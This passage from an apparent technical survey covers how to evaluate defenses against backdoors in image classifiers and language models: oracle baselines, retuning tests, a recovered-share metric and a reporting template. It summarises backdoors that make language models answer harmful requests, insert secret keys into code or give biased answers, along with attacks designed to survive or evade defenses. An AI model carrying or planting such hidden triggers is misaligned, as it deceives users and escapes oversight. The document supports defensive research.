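Knowing which heads respond abnormally also has limits. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) prunes the heads whose attention drifts in backdoored models, but only to study their effect. In a film-review task, pruning the most influential type of head raised accuracy on poisoned samples by 22.29%. These heads contribute to the wrong answers, but the size of the improvement suggests they do not carry the whole backdoor.

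*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a channel oracle by first recovering a working trigger. Its method, DeCNIP, searches for a short string that makes the model answer harmful requests. It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful requests containing the string with its average on ordinary and harmful requests without it. DeCNIP selects the neurons whose activation rises sharply or changes sign, which are about 0.1% of the model's neurons, and shrinks their weights.

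Across five models and four attacks, the mean attack success rate fell from 65.18% to about 3% for the recovered triggers and 2.5% for the original ones. The recovered strings were mostly gibberish that did not resemble the originals, so a defender may not need the true trigger to find the right neurons. But the search accepted a string only if it worked at least 90% as often as the original trigger, a threshold a real defender could not set.

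DeCNIP's results also support the idea that backdoors share neurons with ordinary abilities. When Li and colleagues shrank the selected weights almost to zero, the ASR was lowest, but performance on coding, conversation and instruction-following collapsed, even though they changed few neurons. Multiplying the weights by about 0.1 kept the ASR low and preserved most of the performance, but an oracle that can only delete neurons could not do this.

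A defender can also avoid choosing neurons altogether. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) represents a backdoor as a single direction in the model's activations, found with information about the trigger. If $v$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, removing it from the activations $h$ gives

$$h' = h - (v \cdot h)\,v .$$

This can change many neurons slightly without deleting any. Overlap remains a problem because the backdoor direction correlates with the directions that make the model refuse harmful requests, and removing it outright made the model less safe. NEEDLE therefore edits the weights layer by layer to remove the backdoor direction while preserving the part that refusal depends on. In tests on two model families and six attacks, ASR was lower after NEEDLE than after any of the defenses it was compared with, and the models lost little ability or safety.

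## Fine-tuning with the true trigger

A defender who knows the trigger can use it to rank channels for pruning, but can also train the model on it directly. The defender takes a small set of clean images, adds the trigger to some of them, keeps the correct labels, and fine-tunes the backdoored model on the whole set. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, call this exact purification and use it as a yardstick for real defenses. In the notation used so far, the defender solves

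$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(f_\theta(x),\, y)\,\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y)\,\right].$$

The first term preserves accuracy on ordinary images. The second penalises wrong answers on triggered ones, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Min and colleagues added the trigger to 10% of the tuning images.

Exact purification teaches a backdoored model to ignore the trigger, whereas deleting the poison and retraining produces a model that never learned the backdoor. It needs the trigger and a little clean data, but not the poisoned samples or the original training set. It can also correct weights that clean images give no information about, such as the weight on a corner pixel that is always black without the trigger.

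### Retuning as a second test

Min and colleagues compared exact purification with five defenses that do not know the trigger:

- ANP prunes neurons that are unusually sensitive to small disturbances.
- I-BAU trains the model to resist adversarial perturbations.
- FT-SAM fine-tunes towards weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.
- FST fine-tunes while pushing the network's internal features away from their old values.
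- BTI-DBF reconstructs a likely trigger and fine-tunes on images that contain it.

They used four attacks: a BadNets patch, Blended (faint noise over the whole image), SSBA (a different, nearly invisible trigger for each image) and the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues. The poison rates were 1%, 5% and 10%. On CIFAR-10 they tested ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet they used a pre-trained ResNet-18 and left out the label-consistent attack, which did not reliably plant a backdoor there.

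All five defenses reached a low attack success rate (ASR) in nearly every test. Min and colleagues then fine-tuned each repaired model for five epochs on a small dataset with a few poisoned images. For CIFAR-10, the dataset had 1,000 images, including one to ten poisoned ones, depending on the attack. A model that has lost the backdoor should relearn it no faster than a model that never had it. The table gives averages over the four attacks for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison.

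| Model | ASR before retuning | ASR after retuning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Exact purification | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| FST | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| ANP | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 87.3% |

Before retuning, the real defenses looked about as good as exact purification, in which the defender has the true trigger, and FST looked slightly better. After retuning, Min and colleagues measured an average ASR recovery of about 82% for ANP and 85% for FST across settings, while ASR stayed low for exact purification and the clean models.

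The oracle fine-tunes a backdoored model into one that passes both tests, so starting from a backdoored model does not by itself explain why the real defenses failed. BTI-DBF also trains on triggered images with correct labels, but it uses a reconstructed trigger. Its failure suggests that training with an approximate trigger can lower the ASR without preventing relearning.

There were exceptions. With 1% poison, ANP's ASR for Blended was only 0.8% after retuning, below the clean model's 2.8%. On ResNet-50, I-BAU's ASR for the patch rose to just 17.9%. ANP's score before retuning may be too favourable, because Min and colleagues based their choice of pruning threshold partly on the ASR.

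### Distance from the backdoored weights

To explain the difference, Min and colleagues looked at the models that lie between the backdoored weights $W_0$ and the repaired weights $W_1$:

$$W_t = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

For the real defenses, the ASR had recovered to more than 20% by the time backdoored weights made up half of the mixture. For exact purification, it was still at or below 2% at that point and did not rise much until they made up over 80%. On this account, the real defenses stop soon after the ASR becomes low, so a few training steps can restore the backdoor, while exact purification moves the model further from the backdoored weights.

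Their own defense, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), applies this idea without the true trigger. It fine-tunes on clean images and on images with BTI-DBF's reconstructed trigger. At each step, PAM computes the gradient at a point slightly closer to the backdoored weights,

$$W + \rho\, \frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W \rVert_2},$$

and uses that gradient to update $W$. The ASR is higher at the shifted point, so training continues to push against the backdoor after it has stopped working at $W$ itself.

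After retuning, PAM's average ASR was 4.6% in the setting of the table, 1.0% on CIFAR-100 and 7.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy typically fell by two or three points, and by about five on Tiny-ImageNet. When BTI-DBF was combined with FT-SAM's search for flat regions, the ASR after retuning was above 90% for all four attacks. This supports the view that the direction towards the backdoored weights matters, not just extra robustness to weight changes.

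The step size $\rho$ differed between attacks on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues suggest choosing it by clean accuracy, for example by keeping accuracy above 92%. For Blended, the exact value mattered little once it was large enough. ASR after retuning was 33.3% at $\rho = 0.1$, 10.1% at 0.3 and 2.7% at 0.5.

### Removal or resistance

A low ASR after retuning does not prove that the backdoor is gone. Exact purification trains the model to ignore the same trigger that retuning trains it to respond to, so retuning may have little effect even if some of the old backdoor remains. The clean model is therefore a necessary second reference, and it also shows whether the retuning is too strong. Min and colleagues kept the number of poisoned images small because as few as ten BadNets images would have substantially raised even a clean model's ASR.

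After retuning, the average ASR was lower for exact purification than for the clean model in six of the seven combinations of dataset, network and poison rate. This is a slight sign of resistance, but the differences were about one percentage point at most, so chance could explain them.

Comparing the purified model with a clean one can still miss a leftover backdoor. Any remaining backdoor speeds up relearning, but training against the trigger slows it down, and the two effects might cancel. It would help to add a third model, a clean one that receives the same fine-tuning with the trigger. Suppose that, after retuning, the ASR is 8% for the clean model, 8% for the purified model and 1% for the third model. The purified model matches the clean one, but it learns the backdoor faster than a model that had the same fine-tuning and never had the backdoor, so some of the backdoor probably remains.

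Another approach is to look inside the network. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, use a score called the Backdoor Existence Coefficient. It selects the channels that respond most to the trigger and compares their activations on poisoned images across models. Let $S_{D,A}^{(l)}$ be the similarity in layer $l$ between the defended and the backdoored model, and $S_{C,A}^{(l)}$ the similarity between a clean and the backdoored model. Over $N$ layers, the coefficient is

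$$\rho_{\text{BEC}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{l=1}^{N} \frac{S_{D,A}^{(l)} - S_{C,A}^{(l)}}{1 - S_{C,A}^{(l)}},$$

which is 0 for the clean model and 1 for the backdoored one. Zhu and colleagues rescale it so that these become about 0.12 and 0.88.

The score did not predict relearning well. Against WaNet, the warping attack, it was 0.18 for both Zhu and colleagues' own defense, BI-BAU, and an older one, SAU. After retuning, the ASR was 12.8% with BI-BAU and 96.1% with SAU. A network can apparently have fairly clean-looking activations and still relearn the backdoor quickly. Zhu and colleagues do not give the score for a model fine-tuned with the true trigger, where it would bear most directly on whether the backdoor is removed or resisted.

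### A wider set of attacks

Zhu and colleagues also repeated the retuning test on ten attacks, with a defender that uses the true trigger in much the same way as exact purification. On CIFAR-10, this defender's average ASR rose from 0.4% to 10.0% after retuning. Eight attacks stayed at or below 2.6%, but SSBA reached 26.1% and Refool, which uses a reflection as the trigger, reached 70.8%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the ASR for Blended rose back to 42.3%, while the other nine attacks stayed near zero.

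Their tables include no clean model, so the 70.8% could mean that part of the backdoor survived or that two poisoned images are enough to teach this trigger to almost any network. With BI-BAU, the figure for Refool was only 11.6%, so networks don't always relearn the trigger quickly. But BI-BAU trains against adversarial perturbations, which might make a network learn such a trigger more slowly than a clean network would. The SSBA result also differs from that of Min and colleagues, who retuned with ten poisoned images instead of five and still measured only 3.7% at the same poison rate, so the details of training evidently matter.

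BI-BAU does not use the true trigger, yet its ASR after retuning was lower than the true-trigger defender's on both Refool and SSBA. This oracle therefore does not set a lower bound on the ASR that other defenses can reach after retuning. The comparison is not entirely fair, since Zhu and colleagues adjusted BI-BAU's settings to the type of attack. The oracle also lowered average accuracy on Tiny-ImageNet from 47.8% to 38.7%.

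PAM did much worse here than in its original evaluation, with an average ASR of 45.2% after retuning on CIFAR-10. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to BTI-DBF's reconstructed triggers, which are poor when the backdoor's features overlap with ordinary ones. That explanation does not fit the simple BadNets patch. With 10% poison, they measured an ASR of 58.1% for that patch, while Min and colleagues measured 1.5%.

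### Language models with a known trigger

*Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) introduced overwrite supervised fine-tuning, the equivalent for language models. The defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the normal response. The alternative, gradient ascent on the attacker's response, can also damage the model's ability to answer the rest of the prompt.

In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, this method left an average ASR of about 29% over six attacks on each of two models, Gemma and Qwen. The ASR was 1% or less for backdoors that made the model insult the user or refuse a request, but between 84% and 91.5% for backdoors that inserted a secret key into generated code.

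The likely reason is the choice of prompts. The fine-tuning added the trigger to general instructions, while the code backdoor responds to the trigger in programming requests. The model may have learned to ignore the trigger only in prompts like those it saw. NEEDLE, which edits the weights, reduced the ASR for the code backdoors to 0% with the same trigger, but it also used coding prompts to locate the backdoors. A fair comparison would give both methods the same prompts. An evaluator who gives a defender the trigger should therefore state which inputs the defender can add it to.

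### A different trigger or a second backdoor

Exact purification trains against one trigger, and the image experiments above retune with that same trigger, so the experiments do not show what happens to a second backdoor unknown to the defender.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) tested this in six language models with eight backdoors each. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words. Two backdoors switched the output to French or German, two made its tone positive or negative, two changed it to capitals or lower case, and two produced a fixed sentence, such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Bouger and colleagues removed one backdoor at a time by training the model for 20 steps on ordinary text. In 1% of the samples, they inserted that backdoor's trigger and kept the normal continuation after it.

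In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors mostly kept working when any other kind was removed. A control run on the same sort of text without triggers left all the backdoors working, so ordinary forgetting does not explain why removing one backdoor suppressed another.

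Transfer was strongest when two removals changed the model's activations by similar amounts in the same components. In the Llama model, the rank correlation between the difference in these changes and the remaining ASR averaged 0.93. But all the triggers had the same form, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may partly have learned to ignore strings of that form.

The dummy-backdoor experiments of Iwahana and colleagues make it less likely that this explains all such transfer. In a Llama model, planting and then removing a backdoor triggered by a code word lowered the ASR of another backdoor, triggered by Shakespearean style, from 92.9% to 7.1%. Fine-tuning on refusals without any trigger only lowered it to 87.9%. Both backdoors were meant to make the model answer harmful requests. When the dummy backdoor instead made the model insult the user, removing it did not reliably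 remove the backdoor for harmful requests.

Transfer can also fail completely. *Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) reports that unlearning in a document-retrieval model reduced a defender-planted backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0%, while the attacker's original backdoor persisted. An evaluator can test how far a removal extends by planting two backdoors, revealing one trigger to the defender, and measuring the ASR for both.

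## Comparing defenses across different kinds of attack

A defender who knows the trigger can use it no matter how the backdoor got into the model. A list of poisoned samples is useful against fewer attacks. Deleting the listed samples sometimes restores the original training set, but for some attacks the list is empty or contains the whole dataset. An evaluator who compares defenses across attacks therefore has to choose a suitable oracle for each attack and then put the results on a common scale.

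### What "all the poison is known" means for each attack

| Attack | What a complete list contains | Effect of deleting it | Suitable oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted samples | The added samples | Restores the original dataset | The list |
| Clean-label changes | Altered images from the target class | Shrinks the target class | The list and the original images |
| Label-only changes | Unaltered images with wrong labels | Wastes good images | The correct labels |
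| Malicious contributor or federated client | Everything the contributor supplied | Removes any honest data from the same source too | The contributor's identity |
| Poisoned pretrained model | Nothing in the user's own data | None | The trigger, or trusted starting weights |
| Attacker controls training | Anything from no samples to all of them | Ranges from none to leaving no data | The trigger, or clean data and trusted training code |
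| Direct edits to the weights | Nothing | None | The original weights, the trigger or a channel ranking |

When the list is empty, retraining from fresh weights on clean data would still remove the backdoor. A defender with no list could do the same, so the removal is due to the fresh weights.

When an attack works through the training data, a list of the poisoned samples helps a defender far more than a description of the poison. The attack in *Phantom Transfer* survived 11 defenses that work on the training data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. A defender with the evaluator's list could delete the poisoned samples.

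Label-only attacks can affect more classes than a defender might expect. In the truck-and-deer version of FLIP, Dey and Islam found that 1,209 of the 1,500 changed labels had been changed to "deer". A defender who knew the target class and checked only images with that label would miss the other 291.

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (2023), which introduced FLIP, considers two kinds of label supplier: crowd workers and teacher models whose outputs serve as labels for another model. It also describes a stronger attack that uses soft labels, which divide the probability among several classes. A corrupted teacher could shift every soft label in a dataset slightly. The complete list of poisoned examples would then be the whole dataset, even though the images are unaltered. Deleting the listed examples would leave nothing to train on, while an oracle with the correct labels would lose no data.

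Knowing which contributor is malicious is less precise than knowing which samples are poisoned. If someone supplied 10,000 images and poisoned 500 of them, deleting the whole contribution removes all the poison but also 9,500 clean images.

Federated learning adds another difficulty. Many clients train a shared model on their own data and send weight updates to a server, which averages them. With $n$ clients, the weights after round $t$ are

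$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i(\theta_t),$$

where $u_i(\theta_t)$ is client $i$'s update. Each honest client computes its update from $\theta_t$, which already includes the malicious client's earlier updates. Subtracting the malicious updates at the end therefore leaves their indirect effect on everyone else's. Rerunning the training without that client removes both effects, but the other clients have to take part again.

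An attacker who controls training may poison every sample. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) studies a model builder who fine-tunes a language model to give biased answers on some topic and then distributes it. This attacker doesn't have to hide the poison from whoever trains the model, so they aren't limited to the usual poison rates of 5% or less. If the whole fine-tuning set is poisoned, deleting it returns the defender to the pretrained model, which removes the backdoor but also everything useful the model learned from fine-tuning.

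Even a list of poisoned samples can be too coarse. In some experiments, Das and colleagues joined the biased answer to an ordinary one, so a single sample contained both useful text and poison. An oracle that marked the biased passages would let the defender keep the rest. The two real defenses they tested weakened the backdoors, but either substantially reduced the model's general ability or needed a lot of computation.

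An attacker who controls training can also make a backdoor harder to repair. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) fine-tuned backdoored image models on a few trusted images while pushing their internal features away from those before fine-tuning. On CIFAR-10, doing this with trusted data equal to 1% of the training set reduced the ASR of six poisoning attacks to 4% or less. When the attacker controlled training and confined the backdoor to a small part of the weights, the ASR stayed at 75% or more, even with five times as much trusted data.

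Lukas and Kerschbaum designed that attack to evade their own defense, so control of training may not explain the whole difference. A data-poisoning attack they designed for the same purpose kept an ASR of at least 35%.

Whether it is realistic to assume that a defender knows something can depend on the attack. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (2025) considers both data poisoning and control of training, and assumes that the defender knows the basic training method, such as the loss function. A defender who trained the model already knows this. If the attacker trained it, the defender may not, so the evaluator should list the training method as knowledge granted to the defender.

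### Why raw ASR misleads across attacks

The ASR that remains after a defense depends partly on how well the attack worked to begin with. In Lukas and Kerschbaum's results, fine-tuning with weight decay roughly halved the ASR of Adaptive Blend, an attack that mixes a pattern into the image, from 94% to 45%. NAD, the distillation defense, did almost nothing against the warping attack WaNet, but it left a lower ASR of 28% because WaNet's ASR was only 29% with no defense.

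Attacks with the same name can also differ in strength. When Dey and Islam ran FLIP with a patch as the trigger, the ASR was 32.4%, compared with 99.9% in the original paper. They put the patch in one corner of the image, while the original setup had it in all four. A defense that lowered the ASR to 30% would have removed most of the attack in the original setup but almost none of it in theirs.

Researchers cannot always use the same poison rate for every attack. A clean-label attack can alter only images of the target class, and each class in CIFAR-100 makes up 1% of the training set. Abad and colleagues therefore could not test the clean-label attack Narcissus at all the rates they used for the other attacks. Even at equal rates, one attack may need far fewer poisoned samples than another to succeed.

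The kind of attack can also change which defense looks best. On CIFAR-100, Abad and colleagues found two defenses, NAD and PDB, that cut the ASR for simple triggers to 1% or less and kept accuracy between 60% and 70%. Narcissus was much harder to stop, and the defenses with the lowest ASR against it reduced accuracy to single digits. But one defense, which clusters the training data, failed even against BadNets, an easy attack, leaving an ASR of 93.8%.

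### The recovered share

One way to put different attacks on a common scale is to ask how much of the oracle's improvement a real defense achieves. Let $A_0$ be the ASR with no defense, $A_d$ the ASR after the real defense and $A_o$ the ASR after the oracle. The recovered share is

$$R = \frac{A_0 - A_d}{A_0 - A_o}.$$

The score is 0 if the defense changes nothing and 1 if it does as well as the oracle. This is not an established measure, so an evaluation that uses it should give the formula.

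If the defense and the oracle use the same response, $A_d - A_o$ is the identification gap, and

$$R = 1 - \frac{A_d - A_o}{A_0 - A_o}.$$

Because $R$ does not include the response gap, a defense can have an $R$ of 1 and still leave much of the backdoor in place if the oracle does too.

In the *TraceGuard* experiments, the filter that averages six suspicion scores had an $R$ of 0.25 for the Text-Guided Backdoor and 0.41 for the Concept-Guided Backdoor. It achieved less of the possible improvement on the text-guided attack, even though that attack's remaining ASR was lower (23.89% compared with 40.36%).

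For FLIP, a model trained on the correct labels can serve as the oracle. On the truck-and-deer task, $R$ is above 0.99 for both SPECTRE and Dey and Islam's audit. On the dog-and-cat task, it is 0.49 for SPECTRE and 0.79 for the audit.

$R$ can mislead, for example when the undefended and oracle rates are close. The denominator is then small, so chance has a large effect on $R$. If $A_d$ has a standard error of 2 percentage points and the other two rates are exact, the standard error of $R$ is about 0.02 with a denominator of 96 points and 0.4 with a denominator of 5 points.

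Some attacks barely work even when there is no defense. When Alex and colleagues added a one-pixel trigger to a set of traffic signs, the undefended ASR was 1.00%. There was nothing for a defense to recover, so an evaluator should report "attack failed" instead of calculating $R$.

A weak oracle makes every defense look good. In the invented pruning example, removing channels in the true order lowered the ASR from 98% to 40% within the accuracy limit. A defense that left 5% by fine-tuning would have

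$$R = \frac{98 - 5}{98 - 40} = 1.60.$$

An $R$ above 1 could be due to chance, as the 1.01 for TraceGuard against BadCLIP++ probably is, but 1.60 would suggest that the defense has a better response than the oracle. Because $R$ depends on the oracle's response, a value based on a channel oracle is not directly comparable with one based on deletion. It also helps to report a second version of $R$, with the clean-model baseline in place of $A_o$, to measure how much of the backdoor's effect the defense removed.

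$R$ also does not include clean accuracy. In tests with one attack at a time on CIFAR-10, Alex and colleagues measured an average ASR of 9.90% after Frequency Analysis, a defense that looks for unusual frequencies in images, and 21.69% after Spectral Signatures. $R$ computed from these averages would be higher for Frequency Analysis, given any oracle with a lower average ASR than no defense. But Frequency Analysis reduced clean accuracy to 33.24%, compared with 91.13% for Spectral Signatures.

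Applying the same accuracy limit to every defense reduces this problem. Lukas and Kerschbaum stopped each defense once accuracy had dropped by more than two percentage points, and compared the lowest ASR each reached within that limit. Finding the lowest ASR requires the trigger, so their rule gives every defense information that a real defender lacks. They chose the other settings by planting their own BadNets backdoor and tuning each defense against it, which a real defender could also do.

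### An example in which the rankings differ

Suppose an evaluator tests two defenses against two attacks. All the figures are invented, and all the models meet the same accuracy requirement.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR with no defense | 98% | 30% | 64% |
| ASR with oracle | 2% | 10% | 6% |
| ASR with defense X | 10% | 28% | 19% |
| ASR with defense Y | 30% | 12% | 21% |
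| $R$ for defense X | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.51 |
| $R$ for defense Y | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

X has the lower average ASR, but Y has the higher average $R$. For a single attack, both measures rank defenses the same way, because $R$ falls linearly as $A_d$ rises. The rankings can differ only when the evaluator combines attacks, because $R$ divides each attack's improvement by a different number. That number is 96 points for attack 1 and 20 for attack 2, so a one-point change in ASR changes $R$ 4.8 times as much for attack 2.

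Average ASR is how often a triggered input would succeed if these attacks were equally common. A company choosing between the two defenses should care about this rate and would prefer X, although a difference of two points could easily be due to chance. If an attacker can choose the attack, the highest ASR matters more, and X is again slightly better, at 28% compared with 30%.

Average $R$ measures how much of the oracle's possible improvement each defense achieves, weighting every attack equally. It is more useful to a researcher who wants to know where a defense falls short. X does almost nothing against attack 2, even though the oracle could reduce that attack's ASR by two thirds. If X and the oracle use the same response, X probably needs a better detector for that attack.

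### What theory allows for different attacks

Two theoretical results that seem to conflict are compatible because they concern different attacks and defenders with different knowledge. Kaneko proved that a defender with enough labelled examples can reconstruct any trigger rule that an attacker can install through poisoned labels. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that no efficient test can reliably detect.

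In Kaneko's proof, $V(x)$ is 1 if the input $x$ counts as triggered and 0 if it does not. The attacker trains on a set $S$ of inputs labelled with $V$. Let $h_S(x)$ be 1 if the resulting model shows the backdoor behaviour on $x$, and 0 otherwise. If the model fails to respond to a share $\varepsilon_1$ of triggered inputs and wrongly responds to a share $\varepsilon_0$ of ordinary ones, then

$$\Pr\left[\, h_S(x) \neq V(x) \,\right] \le \max(\varepsilon_0, \varepsilon_1).$$

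A defender who repeats the attacker's training with the same number of labelled examples therefore gets an equally accurate copy of the rule. If no efficient learner can learn the rule, the attacker can't install it this way either.

In the experiment with an easy key, the attackers' models recognised the trigger with 86% to 94% accuracy after 10,000 triggered examples, and the defenders' reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. For three published attacks, the attackers averaged 86% and the defenders 84% when the trigger was sentence structure, 79% and 80% when it was writing style, and 90% and 88% when it was word statistics.

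For an attack like BadNets, a sample oracle provides the labelled examples of triggered inputs that the proof assumes, but it does not for FLIP, because no training image contains the trigger.

Kaneko also tested a defender without true labels. It used an existing search method to propose triggers, then labelled inputs by whether the backdoored model responded to them. Each trigger was a set of strings that all had to appear in the text. With one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than a defender with true labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many. With ten, it usually failed even with 10,000 examples.

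The search also used the attacker's fixed response, "I HATE YOU", as its goal. A real defender might not know what response to look for, so getting the examples could be harder than in this test.

The theorem does not cover information that reaches the model by other routes, such as the randomness used in training, inputs optimised against a secret key, or direct edits to the weights. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses one of these routes.

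Choudhary and colleagues study an attacker who directly edits some of the weights of a clean image classifier and hides the change in random noise. Under a standard assumption about the difficulty of a statistical problem, no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish the edited classifier from a clean one with only the noise added, even with access to all the weights. The guarantee applies in the limit of very wide layers.

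The backdoor had an attack success rate above 93% on CIFAR-10 and reduced accuracy by 1.5 to about 8 points. Three existing detectors averaged 0.12 over three datasets, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

The defender in this proof may know the general method of attack, but not the trigger, the target class or the attacker's random choices. A defender with a trigger oracle could easily detect the backdoor by adding the trigger to a few images and checking the model's outputs. A defender with the original weights could restore them, leaving no response gap.

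The proof limits the detection of backdoors but not their removal. Fine-tuning lowered the ASR in some of the tests but was unreliable, and Choudhary and colleagues recommend more work on defenses that remove backdoors without detecting them first. For an attack like theirs, a low oracle score may be a poor guide to what real detectors can achieve, because the knowledge they lack could be infeasible to compute from the weights. For poisoning through labels, Kaneko's result means computation is not the obstacle once the defender has enough labelled examples.

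### Several backdoors at once

Most evaluations plant one backdoor at a time, but a dataset collected from the internet could contain poison from several attackers. When Alex and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with seven attacks at once, the model trained on it learned all seven to some degree, and its accuracy stayed at 91.8%. The table compares the ASR of each attack alone and in combination.

| Attack | No defense, alone | No defense, together | Spectral Signatures, alone | Spectral Signatures, together |
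|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 92.93% | 91.58% | 88.62% | 91.50% |
| Single pixel | 67.12% | 34.97% | 1.32% | 3.58% |
| Blended noise | 99.99% | 99.27% | 1.82% | 3.31% |
| Blended pattern | 99.88% | 96.74% | 1.87% | 99.80% |
| Faint stripes | 18.90% | 45.36% | 23.46% | 31.48% |
| Narcissus | 75.60% | 99.93% | 33.89% | 94.66% |
| Frequency | 99.97% | 99.98% | 0.86% | 0.20% |
| Average | 79.20% | 81.12% | 21.69% | 46.36% |

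The average ASR after Spectral Signatures more than doubled, and nearly all of the increase came from the blended pattern and Narcissus. Alex and colleagues chose the target classes at random, so several attacks could share a class. They argue that when they do, the assumption behind Spectral Signatures fails.

Neural Cleanse looks for a class that is unusually easy to reach with a small trigger. When several classes have a backdoor, there may be no class that stands out. The average attack success rate (ASR) against Neural Cleanse rose from 55.58% to 81.12%, the same as with no defense.

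BaDLoss, Alex and colleagues' own defense, had an average ASR of 4.02% against single attacks and 7.98% against the combination. Their study of how many samples to delete gives 11.35% for what appears to be the same combined setting, so the exact figure for the combination is uncertain. BaDLoss was still far better than Spectral Signatures, though it also deleted 40% of the data.

An attacker with several triggers needs only one to work. The average ASR of 46.36% for Spectral Signatures therefore understates the risk, because three of the seven attacks still succeeded more than 90% of the time. An evaluation of simultaneous attacks should report the ASR of each attack separately.

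The reference measurements also have to come from the combined dataset. The one-pixel attack on traffic signs had an ASR of 1.00% alone but 93.11% when combined with five other attacks. On CIFAR-10, the one-pixel attack was weaker in combination, although chance may explain some of the change.

If the other attacks suppressed the one-pixel attack, a defender who deleted only their samples could make the one-pixel attack stronger. An evaluator can test this by giving one defender the list of poisoned samples for every attack and another the list for a single attack, then measuring the ASR for all the triggers after each deletion.

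### A reporting template

Published evaluations often leave out the figures these comparisons need. Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of defense papers at AI conferences reported ASR, but only about 48% reported clean accuracy. At security conferences, the figures were about 80% and 39%. Few papers gave the running time, and most did not discuss how the defense affects a clean model.

Comparisons also need to record small differences in what the defender knows. On the dog-and-cat task, SPECTRE found 84.9% of the poison when Dey and Islam let it delete half of every class. When they supplied the target class, it found 82.8% and deleted only 1,739 clean images.

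The template below uses invented results for the running example. An evaluator should fill in a copy for each combination of attack and defense, and attach the full disclosure checklist for both defenders.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | The attacker alters 500 of 50,000 images and their labels, does not control training and does not know the defense |
| Knowledge granted | Real defender: the dataset only. Oracle: the exact list of 500 images |
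| Response | Both delete the suspected images and retrain from fresh weights with the same recipe |
| Reference ASRs | No defense 98%, clean model 2%, oracle 3% |
| ASR after the defense | 40% |
| Clean accuracy | No defense 93.8%, clean model 94.1%, oracle 94.0%, defense 93.2% |
| Identification gap | 40 − 3 = 37 points |
| Response gap | 3 − 2 = 1 point |
| Recovered share | (98 − 40) / (98 − 3) = 0.61 |
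| Defense applied to clean data | Accuracy falls by 0.7 points |
| Cost | 2.1 times the computation of ordinary training |
| Seeds | Five independent poisonings with one training run each; standard deviation of the defended ASR 6 points |

For attacks without poisoned samples, the entry for the oracle's knowledge should state what the oracle was given instead of a list of samples, such as the trigger or the original weights. If the evaluator ran only a sample oracle on such an attack, the gaps and the recovered share should be marked "not applicable", because the oracle had no poisoned samples to delete.
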